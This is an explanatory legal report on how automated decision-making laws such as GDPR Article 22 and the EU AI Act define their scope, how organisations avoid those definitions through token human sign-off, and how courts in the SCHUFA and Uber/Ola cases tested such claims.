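# How AI laws define the automation they cover, and how organisations avoid those definitions

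## What a trigger definition does and when avoiding it pays

Laws on automated decision-making regulate how organisations use computer systems to make, or help make, decisions about people, such as whom an employer interviews, who gets a loan, or which visa applications officials examine closely. Few of these laws cover every such use. Each contains a *trigger definition*, which determines whether the law's duties apply to a given system or decision. Some laws cover only decisions that a computer makes alone, while others also cover decisions to which it contributes. An organisation outside the definition owes none of the duties that depend on it, however much its software affects decisions in practice. Organisations therefore have a reason to arrange their work, or their paperwork, to fall outside the definition.

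An employer that rejects 100,000 applicants a year might use software to score each one on likely job performance. This is *profiling*, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The software then ranks the applicants and marks everyone below a cut-off "reject", and a recruiter clicks "confirm". The recruiter could open the file and overrule the ranking, but has about ten seconds per applicant and almost never does. Lawyers call this a rubber stamp. A more exact term is *nominal sign-off*, which means approval by a human who does not in practice examine the case or depart from the machine's result. Its opposite is *meaningful human involvement*, which means review by someone with the information, time, competence and authority to reach a different result. If a law covers only decisions that a machine makes alone, a great deal of money can depend on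 whether the recruiter's involvement is nominal or meaningful.

Real employers do something close to this. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, engaged with more than 30 employers over about a year and published its findings in March 2026 as *Recruitment rewired*. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026), most of these employers thought their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence showed the tools deciding without meaningful human involvement. SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* is more cautious, saying that many employers are "likely" to be relying on solely automated decisions. The ICO also wrote to 16 organisations, which have since committed to act on its recommendations, according to its *Automated decisions can streamline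 the hiring process* (2026). Findings from some 30 employers don't show how common the practice is across the economy. They also don't establish motive, since an employer that sincerely regards a ranking as advice can end up with the same process as one that added a human click to avoid the legal definition.

### What triggers look at

Some triggers depend on how much a human is involved. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions "based solely on automated processing". Quebec's statute on the *Protection of Personal Information in the Private Sector*, as amended by Law 25, uses "exclusively" instead of "solely". The obvious way to avoid either definition is to involve a person in the decision.

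Other triggers depend on what the system is for. The EU's AI Act reserves its heaviest ordinary duties for "high-risk" systems, which under Article 6 include systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as employment. The classification depends on the system's *intended purpose*, the use the *provider* (the party that develops and markets the system) says it is for, judged from all the provider's materials. The *deployer*, the party that uses the system, has separate and lighter duties. Adding a recruiter does not change what a product is for, so organisations may instead be tempted by *reclassification*, which means describing or redesigning a system so that it falls into a category with fewer duties. For example, a vendor might sell its applicant ranker as a general tool for organising documents.

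Whether a law applies can also depend on how strongly a system's output affects the result. The threshold is low in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which covers technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". The AI Act sets a higher threshold for systems on its list. A provider may exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome. One of the four grounds for this exemption, the *Article 6(3) filter*, is that the system performs only a "preparatory task".

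The argument that a tool only prepares a decision predates the AI Act. Between 2015 and 2020 the UK Home Office used software that took nationality into account to sort visa applicants into three risk levels, and officers gave more scrutiny to those with higher scores. When two campaigning organisations challenged the practice, the Home Office replied that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". It withdrew the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear the case. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, uses the episode to argue that legal categories miss most real systems, which assist officials without replacing them. The episode shows how readily a public body distinguishes sorting from deciding, even where the sorting determines how closely an official examines an application, but it does not show that the Home Office designed the tool to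 escape a definition.

Finally, a definition can depend on how serious the decision is. Article 22 applies only to decisions with legal or "similarly" significant effects. The Canadian directive applies to administrative decisions, meaning those that affect legal rights, privileges or interests, and sets stricter requirements for decisions with more serious effects. An organisation can argue that its decision has only minor effects, or split a serious decision into steps that each look minor.

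Most laws combine several of these tests. The four main instruments do so as follows:

| Instrument | Operative words | Who is bound | What coverage entails |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | "based solely on automated processing", with legal or similarly significant effects | Public and private organisations that control personal data | Prohibition with three exceptions (contract, legal authorisation, explicit consent); safeguards where an exception applies |
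| Quebec, section 12.1 of the private-sector act | "based exclusively on an automated processing" | Anyone carrying on an enterprise | Notice; reasons on request; a chance to put observations to staff who can review the decision |
| Canada, federal directive | "assists or replaces the judgment" | About 97 federal institutions, not private firms | Published impact assessment, notice, explanation, and further duties that rise with the impact level |
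| EU AI Act, Article 6 | Listed purpose, unless "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making" | Mainly providers, with separate duties for deployers | Product rules: risk management, data quality, technical documentation, logging |

The recruiter's click matters a great deal in the first two rows and hardly at all in the others. A Canadian department using the same software would fall under the directive with or without a recruiter, because the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists résumé-screening tools that filter candidates for interview and says the directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision. A private Canadian employer would have no obligations under the directive. Under the AI Act, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, so the vendor of the ranking software cannot use the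 Act's filter.

The duties these definitions trigger differ as much as their wording. In Canada, a department must complete an *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, a questionnaire that assigns the system an impact level from I to IV. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation. Under the AI Act, a high-risk product must be built and documented to meet the requirements that Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, summarises in *High-risk AI systems*. Quebec requires little more than telling people about the automated decision and giving them a chance to respond. All else equal, organisations would probably put more effort into avoiding the AI Act than into avoiding Quebec's notice requirement.

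An amending regulation that took effect in July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for listed high-risk systems, including those used in employment, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the new date as 2 December 2027. The European Commission also proposed restructuring Article 22 of the GDPR, but a draft compromise among member states appeared to drop the idea, according to the *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

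### Compliance, real change and avoidance

An employer that discovers its ranking software meets a trigger can comply with the law. Under Article 22, it must qualify for one of the three exceptions, tell applicants about the automated decision, and let them obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the result.

An organisation can also avoid the duties by changing the process in a way that removes much of the risk that justified them. It might give recruiters the full application, ten minutes to review it and the authority to overrule the ranking. Or it might scrap the ranking and keep software that only checks whether applicants have filled in every mandatory field, a clerical task that the Canadian guide places outside the directive.

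*Avoidance* is a change made to escape a law's duties without changing the risk the law addresses. The ten-second click is the standard example. It adds a recruiter's name to the file, but the same people lose the same jobs for the same reasons.

An employer may hire genuine reviewers only to get outside Article 22, so motive does not separate avoidance from real change. There is nothing wrong with that, and several of these laws explicitly call for human involvement. The Canadian directive requires a human to make the final decision at its higher impact levels. Palmiotto traces Article 22 to the fear that full automation injures human dignity and lets officials and managers abdicate responsibility. If that is the danger, the remedy is a person who takes responsibility. Members of the public in the ICO's focus groups also worried about automated decisions without human oversight. On this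 view, it is fair to limit the special rules to "solely" automated decisions and exempt an organisation that puts a competent person in charge.

The bargain depends on the person being able to change the outcome, and critics doubt that the person usually can. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) complain that the phrase "human in the loop" reassures people without telling them what the human does. They quote the researcher Ben Green, who argues that human oversight policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that these policies open a loophole for agencies that adopt flawed algorithms. They also describe how a draft EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave firms an incentive to claim a human in the loop and explain no further. The UK's newer test of "no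 meaningful human involvement" is aimed at this problem, but *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) records criticism that it also encourages token involvement. The argument for the bargain depends on how often reviewers depart from a machine's result, which is an empirical question.

The idea of avoidance comes from tax law, where the word has the narrower sense of lowering a tax bill within the letter of the law, while evasion means breaking the law. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) study conduct that falls between the two, which they call "avoision", and apply three tests to the AI Act: the conduct must comply with the letter of the law, run contrary to its intent, and be economically rational compared with compliance. Their precedents come from other industries. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers turned to radiation and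 mutagenic chemicals to produce seeds with similar qualities that were not legally "genetically modified". Chrysler designed a 2001 model to count as a light truck rather than a passenger car because light trucks faced less burdensome environmental requirements.

One AI equivalent they foresee is the human "veneer", a person placed on top of a system so that the firm can argue that it is no longer machine-based or autonomous enough to be an AI system. They say that these equivalents are hypotheses and that there is still little documentation of such conduct under the AI Act.

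The recruiter's click may not even pass the first of their tests. If a regulator reads "solely" to include rubber stamps, as the ICO does, nominal sign-off breaches the letter of the law, even if nobody has discovered the breach yet. Often neither the employer nor its lawyers can be certain whether the definition covers a process until someone rules on it.

### When nominal sign-off pays

A simple model shows when an employer that cared only about money would choose the click. The figures are illustrative and do not describe any actual firm or fine. Nominal sign-off pays when

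(number of clicks × cost per click) + (chance of being caught × penalty)

is lower than both the cost of the legal duties and the cost of real review.

Let the employer make its 100,000 decisions a year and pay recruiters 40 euros an hour. At ten seconds each, the clicks take about 278 hours and cost roughly 11,000 euros. Real review at ten minutes each takes nearly 16,700 hours, the work of about ten full-time employees, and costs about 667,000 euros. Suppose that the legal duties would cost 300,000 euros a year and that the penalty for a sham review is 5 million. Complying is then the cheaper of the two honest options, and it is the one the click has to beat:

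(300,000 − 11,000) ÷ 5,000,000 ≈ 5.8%

Nominal sign-off is the cheapest option when the yearly chance of being caught is below 5.8%. At a 2% chance, its expected cost is about 111,000 euros, just over a third of the cost of compliance. At 10%, its expected cost rises to about 511,000 euros, and complying is cheaper.

The threshold depends heavily on the penalty. If the penalty is 1 million euros, the click pays until the chance of being caught reaches about 29%, but at 20 million it pays only until about 1.4%. The number of decisions also matters, because real review costs about 6.70 euros per decision, while much of the cost of the legal duties is fixed. If the duties still cost 300,000 euros at lower volumes, real review would be cheaper for an employer that makes fewer than 45,000 decisions a year. A "solely automated" trigger may therefore push small employers towards the careful human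 review that its drafters had in mind, and leave large ones choosing between carrying out the legal duties and using the click.

The assumed cost of the duties is plausible. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that bringing a system into line with the AI Act can cost as much as 400,000 euros, and that the Act may add up to 17% to development costs. But those estimates are for a different law and are at the top of the range. The chance of being caught is the weakest number in the model. An applicant who receives a rejection email cannot see how long the recruiter spent on the application.

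The model fits triggers that depend on human involvement. For a trigger that depends on purpose or influence, the cost of clicks is replaced by the cost of rewriting a product description, which may be close to zero. If the wording really does exempt anyone who adds a human, however passive, the model's second term, the penalty, disappears, and adding the click pays whenever it costs less than the duties.

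It also leaves out damage to reputation, claims by rejected applicants and the value of catching the software's mistakes, all of which matter in practice. More basically, it assumes that firms make this calculation at all. The employers the ICO examined mostly believed that they were using decision support. A larger fine does little to deter a firm that does not know it is in breach, so clear guidance may achieve more.

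### Precise rules and open standards

Legal theorists have long disagreed about how clear a trigger should be. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats this as an economic question about when to decide what a law requires. With a *rule*, such as a numerical speed limit, lawmakers decide before people act. With a *standard*, such as a duty to drive reasonably, a court or regulator decides afterwards. Rules cost more to write, but standards cost more to apply because each person must work out what a court would later decide. If a law governs the same kind of conduct very often, writing a rule once is worth the cost. People are also more likely to comply when they can find out at little cost what the law requires. By this reasoning, automated hiring seems well suited to rules because it involves thousands of near-identical decisions.

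A rule also errs in ways that everyone can see in advance. It can cover systems that pose little risk (*over-inclusion*) or miss systems that pose a lot (*under-inclusion*). Suppose a law exempted any decision on which a human had spent five minutes. Every employer would know how to qualify, and some recruiters would leave a file open for five minutes while they did something else. A standard such as "meaningful human involvement" is harder to game, but a conscientious employer cannot tell beforehand whether three minutes will be enough. In the cost model, anyone who meets the letter of a rule can cut the chance of a penalty to almost nothing, whereas a standard keeps that chance above zero as long as somebody investigates.

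Kaplow (2012) points out in *General Characteristics of Rules* that precision is separate from timing, and lawmakers can mix the two. Canada's "assists or replaces the judgment" is a standard, but the scope guide settles many cases in advance. The guide excludes software that applies a statutory minimum age of 18. It includes software that summarises a client's information for the officer who decides on eligibility, which a department might reasonably call over-inclusion. "Solely" reads like a precise rule, with a human either present or absent, but it operates as a standard once an organisation points to a human and somebody has to decide whether that person's involvement counted.

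## GDPR Article 22: decisions based solely on automated processing

Article 22 of the GDPR, in force since May 2018, applies when three conditions are met: an organisation takes a decision about someone, it bases the decision "solely on automated processing", and the decision has legal effects or affects the person "similarly significantly". The leading judgment on all three is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the final authority on what EU law means. Lawyers call the case SCHUFA, after the German credit agency whose scores were in dispute.

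### Conditions, exceptions and safeguards

The GDPR does not define "decision". Recital 71, a paragraph of its explanatory preamble, mentions automatic refusals of online credit applications and "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention". The CJEU concluded that the term is broad enough to include calculating a credit score. Legal effects include the loss of a state benefit or the cancellation of a contract. To judge whether other effects are similarly significant, data protection authorities ask whether a decision can seriously change someone's circumstances or choices, affect them for a long time, or exclude them from something. Rejecting someone for a job usually meets this test, while choosing which shoe advert to show them usually does not.

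Article 22 gives people a right "not to be subject to" decisions based solely on automated processing, but lawyers long disagreed about whether it prohibits these decisions or only lets people object to them. If it only let people object, an employer could automate all its rejections and make exceptions for the few applicants who complained. The CJEU held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which an organisation can infringe even if nobody invokes it.

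Article 22 has three exceptions: contract, legal authorisation and explicit consent. Consent is a weak basis in hiring because it must be freely given, and an applicant who wants the job can hardly refuse. The contract exception, which covers decisions necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, is more promising for a large employer. The authorities accept that a business with tens of thousands of applications for one post may need software to draw up a shortlist. They do not accept that automation is necessary where an effective and less intrusive method exists, so an employer with 200 applications would struggle to rely on this exception.

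Under the contract and consent exceptions, people have the right to obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards of its own. Whichever exception applies, the organisation must give people "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 also restricts the use of sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.

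If 2% of the rejected applicants in the earlier cost model ask for a ten-minute human review, the reviews cost about 13,000 euros a year. Clicking "confirm" on every rejection costs 11,000 euros, so on these assumptions the employer saves almost nothing on staff time by choosing nominal sign-off. It gains more by avoiding the duty to explain its software and, above all, the need to qualify for an exception, without which a solely automated process is illegal.

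### Where "solely" came from

France's data protection act of 1978 barred administrative and private decisions about people's conduct that were based only on an automated profile. The European Commission took up the idea in its 1990 proposal for the Data Protection Directive, and it became Article 15 of the final directive in 1995. That article gave people a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affected them and were based "solely" on automated processing meant to evaluate traits such as their work performance, creditworthiness or reliability.

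When the Commission revised the proposal in 1992, it explained that it feared human decision-makers would give a computer's result too much weight because it looked objective. It accepted software as an aid to judgment but objected to strictly applying the results, as when an employer rejects a job-seeker purely on a computerised psychological test. Yet the drafters chose the word "solely", which, read literally, excludes any case in which a person makes the decision by deferring to the computer.

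Germany's Federal Court of Justice adopted something close to the literal reading in 2014, in an earlier dispute about SCHUFA's scores. It held that credit scoring led to an automated decision only when the lender decided exclusively on the score, without further examining the substance. A score that only informed a human's final decision fell outside the rule.

During the GDPR negotiations, the European Parliament's 2014 position would have covered measures based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing. The final text, adopted in 2016, gave people more rights against automated decisions but left out "predominantly". This history helps those who argue for a narrow reading, because the legislators had the option of broader wording and did not adopt it.

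### The regulators' test for token involvement

Before the GDPR took effect, the Article 29 Working Party, a group of national data protection authorities, addressed sham human review in its February 2018 guidelines on automated decisions and profiling (WP251 rev.01). Its successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed them that May. According to the guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people and has no actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated.

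For a decision to fall outside Article 22, the organisation must ensure that human oversight is more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The authorities also expect the organisation to record in its data protection impact assessment how much humans are involved and at what stage.

The recruiter with ten seconds per applicant has the authority to overrule the ranking and may well have the competence. The process still fails as human review because nobody can consider an application in ten seconds. To fix this, the employer has to give the recruiter the applicant's file and enough time to read it. A training course or a job description that grants full discretion would not solve the problem.

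Under the guidelines, organisations can also lawfully avoid Article 22 by involving a person in the decision. If software in effect makes a recommendation, and a person reviews it and considers other factors before deciding, the decision is not solely automated. The authorities set no minimum review time or rate of disagreement with the software. A fixed rate would be a poor test because a conscientious reviewer may agree with good software 99% of the time, and a careless one could meet the rate by overruling it at random. But without such thresholds, investigators have to work out what reviewers did from logs and interviews. The guidelines do not bind courts, although Dutch judges have taken a similar approach in disputes between drivers and ride-hailing platforms. The UK has since added a test of meaningful human involvement to its legislation.

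WP251's test is easiest to apply where the software and the reviewer belong to the same organisation. In credit scoring, however, an agency calculates the score and a bank decides on the loan, so each can say the other is responsible.

### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

SCHUFA sells German businesses forecasts of how likely people are to behave in certain ways, such as repaying a loan. It assigns a person to a group with similar characteristics and predicts that the person will behave as the group has. A lender received negative information from SCHUFA about a woman, identified in the judgment as OQ, and then refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied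 information and its customers made the decisions.

OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected her complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

The CJEU found that all three conditions of Article 22 were met. It held that the concept of a decision was broad enough to include the score. It needed only one paragraph to find that the processing was solely automated, because SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. For the third condition, a legal or similarly significant effect, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse the loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. Because the score played "a determining role" in the grant of credit, calculating it was itself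 a decision under Article 22.

The Court treated the agency's scoring as the decision, and no human took part in it. A loan officer's role mattered only as evidence of how strongly the bank relied on the score. The Court did not ask whether an officer looked at OQ's application, for how long, or with what authority. Adding nominal sign-off at the bank therefore does not take the agency outside Article 22.

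The Court supported this result by arguing that treating the score as only a preparatory act would create "a risk of circumventing Article 22" and a gap in protection. The agency would not have to explain its logic to OQ, because formally it had decided nothing. The bank might have to, but generally could not, because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score. Both companies could therefore follow a plausible reading of the law and still leave OQ without an explanation for the refusal.

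An agency whose scores meet the test needs an exception for the scoring itself. It usually has no contract with the people it scores. The contract exception might still help, because it refers to a contract with "a data controller", which could be the lender, but the agency would have to show that its scoring was necessary for that contract. SCHUFA's other possible exception was section 31 of the German data protection act. The Wiesbaden court doubted that this section was a valid basis, because it regulates the use of scores and not their creation. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court, but said that any national law authorising such scoring must require sound statistical methods, measures against error and discrimination, and a right to human intervention, and cannot relax the GDPR's general conditions for lawful processing.

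In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on trade secrecy in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula was not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

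### How much reliance is enough

The CJEU described how heavily a lender must rely on a score in three ways, without defining any of them: the lender "draws strongly" on the score, a low score leads to refusal "in almost all cases", and the score plays "a determining role". SCHUFA was an easy case because the Wiesbaden court had already found that low scores nearly always led to refusal. It is unclear whether a lender that refuses 70% of applicants with low scores "draws strongly" on the scores.

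Refusal rates can also be misleading. Suppose that 200 of a bank's applicants have scores below its cut-off and that it refuses 196 of them. It then adds income, length of employment and existing debts to its assessment, and again refuses 196. The unchanged rate does not prove that the score is still decisive, because people with low scores often have low incomes and high debts. Reassessing the 196 files with an average score in place of the real one would be more informative. If the bank would then approve 180 of them, the score is still decisive and the added factors have little effect. If it would approve only 20, the other factors explain most of the refusals. The Court did not prescribe such a test, but a regulator with access to the bank's system could run one.

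Lenders therefore cannot avoid Article 22 just by listing more factors. Even a bank that does rely on those factors makes a solely automated decision, and needs an exception, if its own software combines the score with income and debts and then issues the refusal. The agency may then fall outside Article 22, because its score no longer determines the outcome. The applicant can ask the bank how much the score counted, but the bank cannot explain why the score was low, which reopens part of the gap that the Court wanted to close. Both companies fall outside Article 22 only if the score is not decisive and a loan officer really weighs the application.

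Proving that a lender draws strongly on a score is harder still. The GDPR requires organisations to demonstrate that they comply with its basic principles. The CJEU repeated this in SCHUFA but did not say who bears the burden of proving the lender's reliance on the score. An applicant sees only the refusal, and the agency knows what score it supplied but not what the bank did with it. The bank has the records but may not be a party to the case, so a claimant who sues only the agency could lose for lack of evidence about the bank. Regulators are better placed, since they can demand records from both, and the prohibition does not depend on an individual complaint.

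The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank with close ties to business, objects that the ruling places duties on a party that does not control the outcome. The same score might be an automated decision at one bank and only information at another, and the agency may not know which. The remedy is also odd, because an agency employee who reviews a score can correct it but cannot grant the loan.

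The objection is strong on foreseeability, but it is a weaker reason to leave agencies out altogether. An agency controls the score even when it does not control the loan, and nobody else can explain the score or correct its method. An agency can also ask in its contracts how customers use its scores, but a customer can tick a box to confirm that it never relies strongly on the score as easily as a recruiter can click "confirm". The contract would need to require customers to give the agency evidence, such as the share of low-scoring applicants they accept.

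The reasoning in SCHUFA could apply well beyond credit. A company that scores job applicants and sells the scores to employers closely resembles a credit agency if it decides for itself how to process the data. An employer that runs ranking software in-house is a harder case. The ranking could count as a decision under the Court's broad concept if recruiters nearly always follow it. But the Court's argument about a gap in protection concerned three parties, and here the employer both ranks and rejects applicants, so it can explain both steps. Whether or not the ranking itself counts as a decision, the WP251 test covers cases where a recruiter approves the software's result with a ten-second click.

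### Decisions with several stages

In *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), Binns and Veale show how poorly Article 22 fits processes with several steps. They identify five complications, all of which can arise in hiring.

An employer may review most applications carefully but let software reject the weakest fifth without human review. Binns and Veale call this selective automation. A regulator that looks at the process as a whole may find meaningful human involvement, but an applicant rejected by the software would say that no human was involved in the decision about her.

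In the same process, an early step can decide the outcome for most applicants before a person reviews any of them. A hiring manager might spend an hour on each of ten shortlisted candidates, with full authority to choose among them, and never learn the names of the 990 whom the software removed. However careful the manager's review is, it makes no difference to those 990. Binns and Veale warn that attention to the last step can distract from the earlier steps that determined the result.

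It can also be unclear whether the decision is the ranking, the choice of cut-off, or the rejection email. It is not obvious whether to judge significance by what a step could do to people or by what it did to a particular person. A fraud check that lets 99% of customers through hardly affects most of them, but it can be ruinous for the rest. If only actual effects count, the organisation cannot know whether Article 22 applies to someone until it has run the check.

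Binns and Veale doubted that courts could find interpretations that were clear, fair and consistent across realistic cases. SCHUFA partly addresses this doubt by allowing an early step to count as a decision. That helps the 990 applicants, whose removal from the list is both automated and final. It helps less when software only sorts people. The UK Home Office's visa tool, for example, directed applications towards more or less scrutiny. Unless a high-risk rating led to refusal in nearly every case, it would be difficult to show that officers drew strongly on the rating in the sense the Court accepted, even if the extra scrutiny caused some refusals.

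### The response in Germany

In February 2024 the German government adopted a bill to give credit scoring a firmer legal basis by replacing section 31 with a new section 37a. The new section would have authorised both the creation and the use of scores under the GDPR's exception for national law, but barred scores based on sensitive data, a person's name or address, information from social networks, or payments in and out of bank accounts. It would also have banned the scoring of minors. The governing coalition collapsed that November, and the bill lapsed at the end of the parliamentary term.

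Such a law would have accepted that scoring can be an automated decision and regulated what goes into the score. An agency would then no longer need to show that its customers gave its scores little weight.

On the day of the judgment, SCHUFA welcomed the clarification and said that, according to most of its customers, scores were important but usually not the sole deciding factor in whether they signed a contract. If accurate, this weakens the case for applying Article 22 to many of its scores, but a score can be one factor among several and still play a determining role, which is the Court's test. SCHUFA has since announced a simpler score with twelve published criteria, which consumers can follow themselves. This partly addresses OQ's original complaint, whether or not SCHUFA accepts that its scores are decisions.

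### The Digital Omnibus proposal

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The proposal kept the word "solely" and the three exceptions, but it replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a provision that an organisation "may" base a significant decision solely on automated processing, only under one of the exceptions. It also widened the contract exception, which would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

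The second change would matter more in practice. Under the existing guidelines, the employer with 200 applications struggles to show that automation is necessary because its recruiters could read them. The Commission's text would remove that obstacle. An accompanying recital would still have required the employer to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods, but not to prefer a human decision-maker.

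This would weaken the incentive for nominal sign-off, because an employer that can rely on the contract exception has less reason to pretend that a recruiter decides. It could openly automate, inform applicants, and review the cases of those who object. An honest notice and a real review on request may protect applicants better than 100,000 sign-off clicks. But this depends on rejected people knowing about the review and asking for it, and it gives up the assumption that a human should normally take such decisions. EDRi's *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) warns that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

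Member states at first rejected the change. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft of 20 February, deleted the new Article 22 and its recital. EDRi urged governments not to reopen the matter, but they did so within two months. The Presidency reported in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note of 17 April, that several delegations had asked for a compromise. The Presidency restored the amendment in a softer form that kept the right and the prohibition and left the three exceptions unchanged. It moved the looser idea of necessity to recital 38, which would state that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if it "could" also be taken in another way.

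A recital can guide judges but cannot override the article it accompanies, so the softer version would give employers and lenders a good argument on necessity, but one that could still fail. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft of 21 May, made the Article 22 exceptions depend on whether the "processing" is necessary, where the GDPR refers to the "decision". A strict judge could read this as requiring the automation itself to be necessary, although the recital supported the opposite reading.

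The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, the date of the press release in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Rudl's article and White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* concentrate on personal data, AI training and cookies, and neither mentions Article 22. The May draft is therefore a guide to the Council's approach to automated decisions, but not necessarily to its final wording.

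Rijo (2026) noted in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the European Parliament had not adopted a position when the Council did. Stroebele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Parliament's political groups were still far apart in early October. Rudl expects Parliament to adopt its position in February 2027, after which the two institutions can begin to negotiate. Until they agree on a new text, the 2016 version of Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment continue to apply.

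## Uber and Ola: testing the claim that a human decided

Lawsuits by ride-hailing drivers show how courts check a company's claim that a person made a decision. Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, and its Indian competitor Ola ran part of its business through a Dutch company, so drivers from the UK and Portugal sued both in Amsterdam. In one case, four drivers challenged Uber's decision to deactivate their accounts for alleged fraud. In two others, according to the trade site TaxiPoint, six Uber drivers and three Ola drivers sought the data the companies held on them. They also wanted to know how software allocated rides, set fares and scored them for fraud.

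The drivers mainly wanted information. A company whose process falls outside Article 22 can refuse to explain the logic behind it. Uber therefore argued that humans decided whether to deactivate drivers, and that the software allocating rides did not significantly affect them.

### Two employees in Krakow

Uber said that its software only detected possible fraud. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, employees in Uber's risk team then investigated, and Uber deactivated a driver only if two of them agreed. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* adds that the employees followed internal protocols. As described, this is a much stronger human review than a recruiter spending ten seconds on each applicant, because two specialists had to reach the same conclusion.

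The Amsterdam District Court accepted this account in March 2021 because the drivers had not effectively rebutted it, and found that the deactivations were not solely automated. The drivers probably could not have rebutted it, since only Uber knew what its risk team did. The court did order Uber to disclose some of the data behind its accusations.

Uber's software could also automatically block a driver's access to the app while the company investigated a suspicion. The District Court held that a temporary block had no lasting effect and therefore did not affect the driver significantly enough for Article 22.

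A few weeks earlier, the same court had annulled Uber's "automated decisions" to deactivate another group of drivers (UK Human Rights Blog, *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm*, 2021). But Uber had not appeared, so the court gave judgment by default without weighing any evidence of human review. The ruling therefore gives little guidance on what evidence would have been enough to show that a human had decided.

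On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the District Court's finding on deactivation. Uber again relied on its risk team in Krakow, but the appeal judges asked what the team had actually done. TaxiPoint reports that Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and that the drivers had no chance to give their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber also gave no examples or numbers of drivers the team had contacted. The court concluded that Uber had not shown that the human intervention was much more than "a purely symbolic act".

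Uber's vague messages to drivers did not help its case, because they gave the court no sign that an employee had studied the drivers' trips. Uber told all four drivers that its decision was final, but gave only one of them details of what he had supposedly done, according to BDK Advokati. An employee who had studied a driver's trips could have named the suspicious ones. Still, vague messages don't prove that nobody studied the trips, since companies often withhold details to avoid helping fraudsters.

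The two courts heard much the same description of Uber's process but differed on who had to produce evidence about it. The District Court faulted the drivers for not rebutting the description, while the Court of Appeal faulted Uber for not substantiating it. The Court of Appeal's approach fits better with the GDPR's rule that organisations must be able to demonstrate compliance. Under that approach, a company that reviews decisions carefully but doesn't document the review can lose. That seems acceptable, because the company can start keeping records, whereas a driver has no way to find out what happened in Krakow.

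The Court of Appeal found that Uber had not proved that its employees looked before clicking "confirm". It did not establish that they failed to look, so the judgment is good evidence of what companies must be able to show, but weaker evidence of how Uber's staff worked.

The court also refused to let Uber use trade secrecy to withhold information that drivers needed to understand the decisions. In October 2023, a court found that Uber had not complied with the April ruling and ordered it to pay 584,000 euros in penalties, plus 4,000 euros for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The October ruling concerned only two drivers. Refusing to explain these decisions probably cost Uber far more than reviewing them properly would have.

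### Rides, fares and fraud scores

Uber collects ride requests over a short period and matches them with nearby drivers in a batch. No employee approves the matches, and adding one would be impractical because passengers expect a car within minutes. Uber argued instead that the matching had no legal consequences and did not significantly affect drivers. The District Court agreed, as the law firm De Clercq explains. It accepted that the system had some influence on the work drivers got, but did not consider it great enough.

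The Court of Appeal disagreed, because the matching affects how much drivers earn. It reached the same conclusion about Uber's "upfront pricing", which calculates a fare before the trip begins. A driver loses a few minutes when matched with one distant passenger, but thousands of matches largely determine the driver's income. Whether a process has significant effects can therefore depend on whether a court considers a single decision or a year of decisions.

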